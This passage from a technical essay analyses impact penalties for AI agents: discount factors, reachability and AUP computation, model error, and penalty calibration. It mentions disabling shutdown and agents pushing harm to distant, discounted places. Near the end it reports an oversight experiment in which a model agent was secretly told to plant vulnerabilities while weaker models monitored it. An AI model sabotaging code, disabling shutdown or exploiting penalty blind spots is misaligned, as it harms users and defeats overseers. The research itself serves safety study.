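This is positive once the two errors together exceed γ(1−γ), the value of a one-step delay. At γ = 0.9 that value is 0.09, and errors of 0.01 are too small to matter. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.0099, and at γ = 0.999 about 0.001, so with the same errors a gain can appear as a loss in the upper bound.

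Here the false term adds at most ε/4 = 0.0025 to the upper bound on a penalty of about 0.5. It matters more when the true penalty consists only of delays, or when hundreds of targets have false terms.

### The precision needed to detect a delay

To prove that an option has become one step slower to reach, the designer needs a positive lower bound on its term. If the option was d steps away, the true term is γ^d(1−γ), and the lower bound can be as much as 2ε below that. So ε has to be less than γ^d(1−γ)/2. Since n sweeps guarantee a width of γⁿ, this takes

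n > d + ln( 2/(1−γ) ) / ln(1/γ)

sweeps. Each further step of distance adds one sweep. For γ near one, the second part is about 1/(1−γ) · ln(2/(1−γ)).

| γ | Width needed for a delay at distance 1 | Sweeps for that width | Sweeps for a width of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 30 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 529 | 459 |
| 0.996 | 0.002 | 1,552 | 1,149 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 7,599 | 4,603 |

A fixed width of 0.01 is narrower than necessary at γ = 0.9 but twenty times too wide at γ = 0.999. Raising γ lengthens the effective horizon and shrinks the difference the designer has to detect. This smaller difference brings back the logarithm from the count for unscaled auxiliary values.

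These counts are guaranteed to be enough, but many worlds need far fewer sweeps. In the room with two vases, a run starting from 0 gets every score exactly right after two sweeps. In the world with the jammed door, at γ = 0.999, paired runs starting from 0 and 1 need about 3,800 sweeps to prove that the far side is harder to reach from one step behind the door than from right in front of it.

### Attainable utility preservation

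If AUP uses K auxiliary rewards and every estimated value is within ε of the true one, then the absolute difference between the estimates for the action and for doing nothing is off by at most 2ε. PENALTY sums these differences over the rewards, so it is off by at most 2Kε. SCALE contains only one value per reward, so it is off by at most Kε. Turner and colleagues use the 2Kε bound when they prove that the penalty converges during learning. To get PENALTY within an error δ, they require each value to be within δ/(2K) of its true value.

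For the ratio, let P and C be the true PENALTY and SCALE, and P̂ and Ĉ the estimates. Then

P̂/Ĉ − P/C = [ (P̂ − P) · C − (Ĉ − C) · P ] / (Ĉ · C)

Putting in the two error bounds, and using the fact that Ĉ is at least C − Kε, gives

| P̂/Ĉ − P/C | ≤ ε · (2 + P/C) / (C/K − ε)

provided that C/K is greater than ε. Here C/K is the average auxiliary value of doing nothing. Adding more auxiliary rewards doesn't loosen the bound as long as this average stays the same.

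Turner and colleagues derive a similar bound, but they use the smallest SCALE in any state and the largest sum of SCALE and PENALTY. This is enough to prove convergence. For a certificate, it is better to compute the bound separately for each state, so that a state with a small SCALE doesn't loosen the bounds in other states.

If every auxiliary reward is at least some positive number r_min, then C/K is at least r_min/(1−γ). The error ε in the values can therefore grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ) while the error in the ratio stays about the same, so the designer should aim for relative accuracy. With one reward for each intact vase and γ = 0.999, doing nothing is worth 1,000 under each reward. Breaking the left vase has a PENALTY of 999 and a SCALE of 2,000, so the ratio is 0.4995. Computing the values to within 10 takes 4,603 sweeps and gives this ratio to within 0.025. Computing them to within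 0.01 would take 11,508 sweeps and give the ratio to within 0.000025.

The designer can tighten the interval by rewriting the formula. The values of doing nothing appear in both PENALTY and SCALE, and ordinary interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as unrelated. In this example the intervals are 990 to 1,000 for the three values of 1,000, and 1 to about 11 for the left-vase value after the breakage. Computing PENALTY and SCALE separately puts the ratio between 0.4895 and 0.5096. But breaking a vase can't increase either auxiliary value, so the ratio also equals

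1 − Σ_i Q_i(s, a) / Σ_i Q_i(s, nothing)

where each value appears once. This lowers the upper bound to 0.5045.

A relative accuracy of 1 per cent is too coarse for reversible changes. Covering the vase with a cloth for a step loses only γ out of 1,000. Proving that it loses anything requires ε to be less than γ/2, which takes 7,599 sweeps, the same number as for a one-step delay in reachability. The switch that prevents shutdown poses the same problem. In Turner and colleagues' one-step comparison, disabling shutdown is worth 1,000 and doing nothing is worth 999, so an error of 1 in each value could hide the difference.

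The designer doesn't need SCALE to find out which of two actions has the smaller penalty in a given state, because SCALE is the same for both. SCALE matters only when the agent weighs the penalty against its task reward.

Turner and colleagues prove that if the designer divides by the PENALTY of some mild action instead of by SCALE, adding a constant to every auxiliary reward leaves the ratio unchanged. But this ratio is harder to certify. If the mild action is reversible, its PENALTY doesn't grow with the effective horizon, so relative accuracy in the auxiliary values is no longer enough. With the left-vase reward alone and the cloth as the mild action, the denominator at γ = 0.999 is about 1 instead of 1,000, and certifying it to within 1 per cent takes about 12,200 sweeps.

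An error in the penalty can also build up in the agent's own value function. If the deduction is wrong by e in the same direction at every step, the agent's discounted total is wrong by e/(1−γ_task), where γ_task is the task's discount factor. At Turner and colleagues' default of 0.996, the deduction must be correct to within 0.00004 to keep the error in that total within 0.01.

### The future-task reward

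The future-task reward avoids some of this loss of accuracy. In a deterministic world, its value for each task is the smaller of the reachability from the current state and the reachability from the baseline. This involves no subtraction, so the smaller of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds are at most ε apart. The task probabilities add up to 1, so the average of these values, weighted by those probabilities, is also known to within ε.

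The factor D, which rises from 1−γ to 1 when the current task ends, keeps the error from building up over time. If the task ends at step T, the agent's discounted total is off by at most

βε · [ (1−γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) + γ^T ] = βε

whatever γ and T are.

When arrival times are random, the two reachabilities no longer determine the reward that Krakovna and colleagues define. That reward depends on the average of γ^max(N, N′), where N and N′ are the independent arrival times of the agent and the reference agent. This average is at most the smaller of the two reachabilities and at least their product. Suppose an option is equally likely to be 10 or 90 steps away for each agent. At γ = 0.9 both reachabilities are 0.17, so the bounds are 0.03 and 0.17, and further sweeps can't narrow them. The true value is 0.09, because both agents have arrived by step 10 only a quarter of the time.

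A direct solution treats each pair of states as one state, so a world with 1,000 states has a million pairs per goal. If the designer already has the optimal policy for the goal, it takes less computation to find each agent's probability of having arrived within n steps and multiply the two, which gives the probability that both have arrived. Stopping after n steps leaves an error of at most γ^(n+1).

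### Counting the whole job

Solving one reachability problem gives the scores from every state to one target. Computing even a single penalty requires the scores from two states to every target, and so a separate problem must be solved for each target. AUP requires solving only one problem per auxiliary reward, which is why Turner and colleagues expect it to scale better.

Take a deterministic world with 1,000 states and five actions. One sweep updates 5,000 transitions. A single run from 0 is enough for each target or reward, because adding the guaranteed error to its result gives an upper bound. For 1,000 targets or 30 auxiliary rewards, the general formulas give these totals:

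| What the designer certifies | Transition updates at γ = 0.99 | Transition updates at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Reachabilities to within 0.01 | 2.3 billion | 23 billion |
| Reachabilities, to detect a one-step delay at distance 1 | 2.6 billion | 38 billion |
| Auxiliary values to within 1 per cent of 1/(1−γ) | 69 million | 690 million |
| Auxiliary values, to detect a loss of γ | 79 million | 1.1 billion |

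Reachability takes 33 times as many updates as AUP because it involves solving 33 times as many problems. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the number of updates by ten at a fixed relative accuracy, and by about fourteen if the designer wants to detect delays. At a billion updates per second, the largest calculation takes 38 seconds. If every action could lead to every state, the same calculation would take more than ten hours, and AUP would need about 19 minutes.

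For reachability in a deterministic world, the formula is more conservative than necessary. The shortest path to any reachable target has at most 999 steps, so a run that starts from 0 stops changing after at most 999 sweeps. One more sweep without changes proves that every score is exact, so the total is at most 5 billion updates at any γ.

Backward searches for shortest paths take even less computation, five million steps for all 1,000 targets, and they detect every delay exactly. For a single penalty, the designer can instead search forward from the current state and from the baseline, which takes only 10,000 steps. Krakovna and colleagues made the same simplification in their experiments, using shortest paths to update reachabilities as the agent explored.

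Exact methods can also compute auxiliary values in a deterministic world, with running times that don't depend on γ. Karczmarz (2021), in *Improved Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Deterministic MDPs*, credits Madani and colleagues with an algorithm that runs in time of order mn for n states and m transitions, if all transitions have the same discount factor. That is about five million operations per reward, or 150 million for 30 rewards, ignoring constant factors. By this rough count, value iteration is competitive at γ = 0.99, though its values are only approximate, while the exact algorithm needs fewer operations at γ = 0.999.

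Shortest paths no longer suffice if moves have costs. Krakovna and colleagues point out that discounted reachability accounts for the time taken to reach a state but not for any reward lost on the way, and they suggest adding a term for the lost reward. The designer would then have to find the path with the lowest discounted cost between every pair of states. This is harder than finding ordinary shortest paths because the first part of a best path need not be a best path. A simple method needs on the order of mn² operations, or five billion here. Karczmarz's algorithm needs on the order of n^(3/2) · m^(3/4), or about 19 million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

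In larger worlds, the number of state pairs becomes a problem before the number of sweeps does. A table of reachabilities holds a million numbers for 1,000 states, and would hold a trillion for the million states of a large room with ten vases. Krakovna and colleagues call their exact measure intractable beyond gridworlds and suggest using a representative set of target states. About 18,400 randomly drawn targets are enough to estimate the average loss between two given states to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however many states there are. The estimate would still miss an action whose only effect is to destroy a handful of options out of a million.

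## Choosing a discount factor for an impact penalty

Designers rarely have a value of γ in mind, but they can more easily say how many steps away the options worth protecting are and how much weight they should get at that distance. Those two numbers determine γ and the number of sweeps.

### From a distance and a weight to a number of sweeps

If an option d steps away should have weight w, then γ^d = w, so

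γ = w^(1/d)

The general count for a reachability interval of width ε is ln(1/ε)/ln(1/γ). With this γ it becomes

n ≥ d · ln(1/ε) / ln(1/w)

For ε = 0.01, this gives approximately:

| Distance (steps) | γ for w = 0.5 | Sweeps | γ for w = 0.9 | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.986 | 332 | 0.9979 | 2,185 |
| 500 | 0.9986 | 3,322 | 0.99979 | 21,854 |
| 5,000 | 0.99986 | 33,219 | 0.999979 | 218,543 |

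The number of sweeps is proportional to the distance, but it rises much more steeply as the weight w approaches 1. Near 1, ln(1/w) is close to 1−w, so halving the gap between w and 1 roughly doubles the number of sweeps. A weight of 0.9 takes 6.6 times as many sweeps as a weight of 0.5, and a weight of 0.99 takes 69 times as many. A weight of 0.5 is therefore a sensible starting point.

A width of 0.01 is enough to detect that such an option has gone, but not always that it has moved one step further away. Detecting that one-step move takes about 410, 5,750 and 74,000 sweeps at half weight for the three distances, according to the formula for detecting delays, so the number of sweeps grows somewhat faster than the distance.

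The choice of w and d also determines how the penalty weighs lost options against delayed ones, because the effective horizon is about d/ln(1/w) steps. If an option 5,000 steps away has half weight, losing one option adds as much to the penalty as delaying about 7,200 equally distant options by one step each. The penalty for blocking a nearby fire exit so that it takes another hundred steps to reach is then only 1.4 per cent of the penalty for destroying it.

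Suppose the designer wants the penalty for that blockage to be at least a quarter of the penalty for losing the exit. Then 1−γ^100 must be at least 0.25, so γ can be at most 0.9971. Giving a storeroom 50 steps away at least half weight requires γ to be at least 0.9862, so any value from 0.9862 to 0.9971 meets both requirements. If the storeroom is 500 steps away, γ must be at least 0.9986, so no value meets both. The requirements conflict whenever the storeroom is more than about 240 steps away, and more computing power doesn't change this.

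### The case for a high discount factor

Designers usually want γ close to one because they don't know which options people will want later. If they knew, they could protect those options directly in the reward. An impact measure is for cases where they can't predict this, and the goals people turn out to have may be more than a hundred steps from the agent.

Every γ below 1 neglects options beyond some distance, so this reasoning alone seems to lead to γ = 1, where delay does not reduce an option's value. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) offers a possible stopping point. It proves that every finite MDP has a Blackwell discount factor, a number below 1 above which any policy that is optimal for the discounted problem stays optimal for every discount factor closer to 1. But this threshold only determines which policy is best. In the example of the storeroom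 with a 50-step corridor and a risky jump, the corridor becomes the better route at γ ≈ 0.91. At γ = 0.92 the agent would choose the right route, but the storeroom's weight would be only 0.015, so the designer still has to choose how far away an option can be and still count.

Another argument for a high γ is that a permanent loss is usually worse than a delay, but there are exceptions. A fire exit that takes a hundred steps longer to reach may be useless in a fire, while breaking eggs to make an omelette is irreversible but acceptable. The designer can allow for the eggs with a large task reward, or with weights on individual states, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback. The fire exit is harder to handle, because raising γ makes losses matter more only by making delays matter less.

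Computing time is no obstacle for small models. The largest calculation in the 1,000-state world took 38 seconds at γ = 0.999. Policy iteration may be even less sensitive to the discount. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026) tested a version for models whose transition probabilities are only known to lie within certain sets, using exact fractions. On four standard benchmarks, this version needed at most a few dozen iterations, even with the size parameter at 256. The counts followed similar trends at all the discount factors tested, although the theoretical bounds rose as γ approached one.

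*Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs deterministic discounted MDPs, with at most two actions per state, on which Howard's policy iteration takes exponentially many iterations. Post and Ye's polynomial bound for deterministic MDPs holds at every discount factor, but it applies to the simplex method, which changes one action at a time, and not to Howard's method. Howard's method still takes a polynomial number of operations at any fixed γ, so the discount factor in the exponential examples has to approach one very quickly as the model grows.

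The choice of solver can matter more. *Inexact Policy Iteration Methods for Large-Scale Markov Decision Processes* (2024) compares methods that evaluate each policy only approximately. On a model of a spreading infection, the fastest method at low discount factors was not the fastest at high ones, where two of the variants failed to converge within the limits.

No published study appears to have measured how the computation needed to certify an impact penalty changes with γ. The closest evidence is these solver comparisons and Rawat's counts on random fifty-state processes, none of which involves a baseline or a difference between two scores. The claim that certification takes little computation at a high γ therefore rests on arithmetic and on results from related problems.

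### The case for a lower one

A designer can't act on an interval that includes both harmless and harmful values. A lower γ helps because it gives a narrower interval for the same number of sweeps, but it also shrinks the effect the designer is trying to detect, which offsets much of the benefit. Proving that the agent has lost access to the storeroom 50 steps away takes at most 57 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 119 at 0.99 and 743 at 0.999.

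A better argument for a low γ is that models are least reliable about the distant future. Suppose the model of the room leaves out a one-in-a-thousand chance, at each step, that an intact left vase falls off its shelf. Under the left-vase reward, the model's value for an intact vase is 1/(1−γ), and the true value is 1/(1−0.999γ).

| γ | Value in the model | True value | Error | Bound from the standard lemma |
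|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 909 | 9,091 | 99,990 |

A certified interval around 1,000 would be correct for the model and wrong by half for the room.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that no error can be worse than in this example. If the model misplaces at most a share p of the probability in any one step, and rewards between 0 and 1 are correct, the value of any policy is off by at most

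1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p))

The proof tracks the overlap between the model's and the world's probability distributions. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1−p of the overlap, so at least (1−p)^t remains after t steps. The standard simulation lemma instead allows a further loss of p at every step, even after the overlap has reached zero, so the last column exceeds the largest possible value in the bottom row. Since the proof's bound holds for every policy, it also holds for the auxiliary values.

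Model error thus works like extra discounting by a factor of 1−p per step. With p at 0.001, keeping the error below a tenth of the largest possible value requires a γ of at most about 0.991. Keeping at least half weight at 50 steps requires a γ of at least 0.986. Between these limits, computing an interval of width 0.01 takes from 332 to about 514 sweeps.

The designer also has to know p. A good average score on one-step predictions doesn't supply it, because p is the worst case over all states and actions. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. The version with the lowest one-step error was the worst planner at a long horizon, though with only three versions, the study couldn't rule out other differences between them as the cause. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*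 (2026) describes the general problem that small errors feed into later predictions and grow, and states that no known remedy eliminates it.

Still, predictions don't always become less accurate as they extend further ahead. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), the error of one learned model grew exponentially with the length of the prediction, but the errors of three others changed less. On a task with a spinning object, error fell with length, probably because the object came to rest. Many permanent losses are similarly easy to predict far ahead, because a broken vase, for example, stays broken.

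Some errors also cancel in the penalty. In the room with the unmodelled hazard, with γ = 0.999 and the left-vase reward as the only auxiliary reward, breaking the vase has an AUP ratio of 0.999 in the model. This is close to the true ratio of 0.998, even though the model's value in the denominator is wrong by half.

Research on planning also supports short horizons, though it transfers only partly. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) estimated models of random ten-state MDPs from small samples, computed the best policy at various discounts, and evaluated each policy at γ = 0.99. With little data, the best planning discount was below 0.99, and it rose as the data increased. They attribute this to overfitting. For a fixed reward function, a higher γ allows more policies to be optimal under some transition probabilities, so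 a planner with poor data has more ways to pick a bad one.

An impact penalty uses the values of the policies behind its scores but doesn't execute those policies. Computing a value at γ = 0.9 doesn't correct an unreliable value at 0.99, because the two are different quantities. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) extends the case for short horizons to agents that can't see the whole state. Its bound on the loss from planning with a short horizon and an imperfect model is small when actions hardly affect what happens next, or when all states have similar values. Under the left-vase reward, the values of an intact and a broken vase differ by 1/(1−γ), the largest amount possible, so the bound gives little reassurance to a designer worried about irreversible acts.

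The remaining reason for a lower γ is that reversible disruptions, such as blocking the fire exit, also matter. But the agent's own movement is also a reversible disruption, and at γ = 0.9 one harmless step in the corridor was penalised far more than sealing the storeroom. A designer who wants to penalise blocking the exit needs either a γ low enough to penalise a hundred-step delay and high enough not to penalise walking, or a separate term for permanent losses.

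### Harm beyond the horizon

Suppose a cleaning robot may take any action that lowers the sum of reachabilities by at most 0.5, and must refer any other action to a person. The robot can get rid of solvent by pouring it down a drain, but this ruins twenty storerooms, each 1,000 steps away. The world is deterministic, and the robot's model of the drain is accurate.

At γ = 0.99, each storeroom has a weight of about 0.00004, and losing all twenty lowers the sum by 0.0009. A shortest-path search computes this decrease exactly, so the certified interval has width zero, but the robot still pours the solvent away.

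This results from the designer's choice of discount, not from loose bounds or unreliable predictions. At that discount, twenty ruined storerooms count for less than a five-hundredth of the threshold. The action crosses the threshold only if 20 · γ^1000 exceeds 0.5, which requires γ above 0.9963. With γ at 0.9963, computing an interval of width 0.01 takes only about 1,250 sweeps, even without the shortest-path search. A high γ is therefore clearly the better choice for this robot, but only up to some distance. If the storerooms were 10,000 steps away, γ would have to exceed 0.9996.

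Averaging can hide the same harm at any γ. If the threshold applies to the average over a million states rather than the sum, losing twenty options lowers the average by at most 0.00002, even at γ = 1.

Discounting also gives an optimising agent a reason to move harm further away, so the harm it does is likely to be the harm that is discounted most. If the robot must ruin one storeroom and can choose which, it minimises its penalty by ruining the most distant one it can affect. At γ = 0.99, each additional hundred steps of distance reduces the penalty by 63 per cent.

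### Scoring loss and delay separately

The designer can split the penalty into two terms instead of using a single discount factor. One term counts the options that the agent has made unreachable, without any discount, and the other measures the discounted loss at a moderate γ. The table compares this mixed design with a single discount. The mixed penalty is the discounted loss at γ = 0.99 plus 1 for each option permanently lost.

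| Action | γ = 0.99 alone | γ = 0.999 alone | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmless step along the corridor | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Adding 100 steps to a fire exit beside the agent | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Sealing a storeroom 50 steps away | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.61 |
| Sealing a storeroom 5,000 steps away | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The mixed design is the only one of the three that penalizes sealing the distant storeroom more than blocking the exit. It would also stop the robot with the solvent, which would face a penalty of just over 20. The designer can set the relative weight of loss and delay directly by multiplying the two terms by different constants. Computing the interval for the discounted term takes 459 sweeps, and counting the lost options takes one graph search per target, whatever the distance.

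When outcomes are random, the designer has to decide what "lost" means. Hartmanns describes graph-based tests for two cases, targets that the agent can't reach and targets that some policy is certain to reach. In the storeroom example, bricking up the corridor leaves a jump that works one time in a hundred, so the agent can still reach the storeroom, but no policy is certain to. A design that penalises the loss of certainty therefore detects the change.

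A repair that works one time in a million but can be retried forever passes both tests, because it eventually succeeds. The discounted term still detects the damage if the option is nearby. The mixed design misses damage that is both far away and almost impossible to repair.

A step budget for repairs would cover that case as well. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) covers both whether an agent can undo an action and whether it can do so within a budget, in planning problems where an action can have several outcomes. Reversals that depend on repeated attempts and fair luck fail the budget test because their cost has no limit. The agent can ask a human before taking an action that is irreversible or has no acceptable worst-case cost of reversal. A step budget needs no discount factor, but a budget of 200 steps treats a reversal that takes 201 steps the same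 as one that takes a million.

### Stopping early and scoring fewer targets

When the designer only needs to know whether a penalty exceeds a threshold, the computation can stop as soon as the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. Hartmanns describes the corresponding rule for model checkers. If the interval still contains the threshold, the program should report "unknown" or continue with a smaller ε. As of 2021, none of the three tools he examined appeared to make this check.

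For relative reachability, paired runs leave the penalty uncertain by at most 2γⁿ after n sweeps. If the true penalty differs from the threshold by m, the decision takes at most about ln(2/m)/ln(1/γ) sweeps. At γ = 0.999, that is 1,386 sweeps for a difference of 0.5 and 5,296 for a difference of 0.01. Stopping early therefore saves many sweeps when the penalty is far from the threshold, but the number needed still grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon. If the penalty is exactly at the threshold, the decision may never resolve, so the designer has to limit the number of sweeps and treat "unknown" as a refusal.

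Scoring only a representative set of targets saves more at every γ. But a random sample can miss the twenty storerooms, and a designer who picks the targets by hand again has to list what the robot must spare.

Weights on the targets can make a storeroom count more than a square of floor, but they can't undo the discount. At γ = 0.9, a weight of 194 makes a storeroom 50 steps away count fully, but when the robot reaches the door, the same storeroom counts 194 times as much as it should.

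In deterministic worlds, the designer can compute discounted reachability from shortest paths, so these ways of saving computation are unnecessary for it. The designer can try several discounts on a list of test actions and keep the one that ranks the actions sensibly.

### Calibrating the penalty against observed harm

Overman and Bayati leave the scores as they are and adjust how strongly the penalty counts. At each step their method considers a set of candidate actions, one of which is a safe baseline such as deferring to a person. Several overseers score every candidate, and the penalty Δ is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores for an action and for the baseline. The method picks the action with the highest utility minus λ_t · Δ. It then observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1, which says how bad the outcome was, and updates

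λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η · (ℓ_t − α)

where α is the loss rate that the designer is willing to accept and η is a step size. After harm the agent becomes more cautious, and after harmless actions it slowly relaxes.

Adding up the updates shows why the rate stays under control. The average loss over steps 0 to t is exactly

α + (λ_{t+1} − λ_0) / (η · (t+1))

so it can stay above α only if λ keeps growing. But once λ reaches some level λ_safe, the penalty outweighs the advantage of every harmful action, the loss is zero and λ falls again. It can therefore never exceed λ_safe + η, and the average loss is at most

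α + [ (λ_safe − λ_0)/η + 1 ] / (t+1)

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary picks. It requires the baseline to be harmless and every harmful action to have a positive penalty. The baseline can be harmful, though. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash.

In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. Half the time, the most thorough patch came with a secret instruction to plant a vulnerability. Ten instances of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, acted as overseers, and each saw the patch and four random files.

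| Target rate | Patches with a planted vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method tracked its targets well, but at a target of 5 per cent the agent solved about half as many issues as it did without oversight, and only slightly more than with the baseline alone. In a text-based game with ethical choices, targets of 5 and 10 per cent gave violation rates of 6.2 and 10.9 per cent over 100 steps, compared with 21.5 per cent for an agent without the penalty.

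One smaller experiment used real AUP scores, which value iteration computed at γ = 0.99. An agent crossed a grid where the number of animals it might harm rose and fell with the seasons. At nearly equal rates of harm, the calibrated agent earned a reward of 70 and an agent with a fixed λ earned 62. Overman and Bayati didn't vary γ, so the experiment doesn't show how the discount affects calibration.

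They show that λ_safe is at most B/κ, where B is the largest utility advantage of any action over the baseline and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. If the overseers' scores are discounted reachabilities, κ depends on the discount factor. For example, κ is γ^50 if the least-penalised harmful action destroys one option 50 steps away. With B = 1, η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the guarantee then allows a total loss of up to about 1,941 beyond the target rate at γ = 0.9, but only about 18 at γ = 0.99. If each harmful action has a loss of 1, these totals count harmful actions. Calibration can make up for a low discount factor, but the agent may do a great deal of harm before λ is high enough.

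If certified intervals guarantee that each of K scores is off by at most ε, the penalty on a harmful action can still be too small by up to 2Kε, and Overman and Bayati's bound becomes B/(κ − 2Kε). With one score and ε = 0.01, the denominator drops from 0.605 to 0.585 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, κ is only 0.005, so the denominator becomes negative and the bound no longer applies.

The method also learns only from harm that someone observes. If the loss from an action becomes known up to D steps later, the bound grows by D/(t+1). People may not discover a ruined storeroom until they need it, and until then the controller counts the action as harmless and becomes less cautious. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Permanent losses raise a similar problem, because a target rate of 5 per cent over 1,000 decisions permits about 50 ruined storerooms, and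 later caution doesn't restore them.
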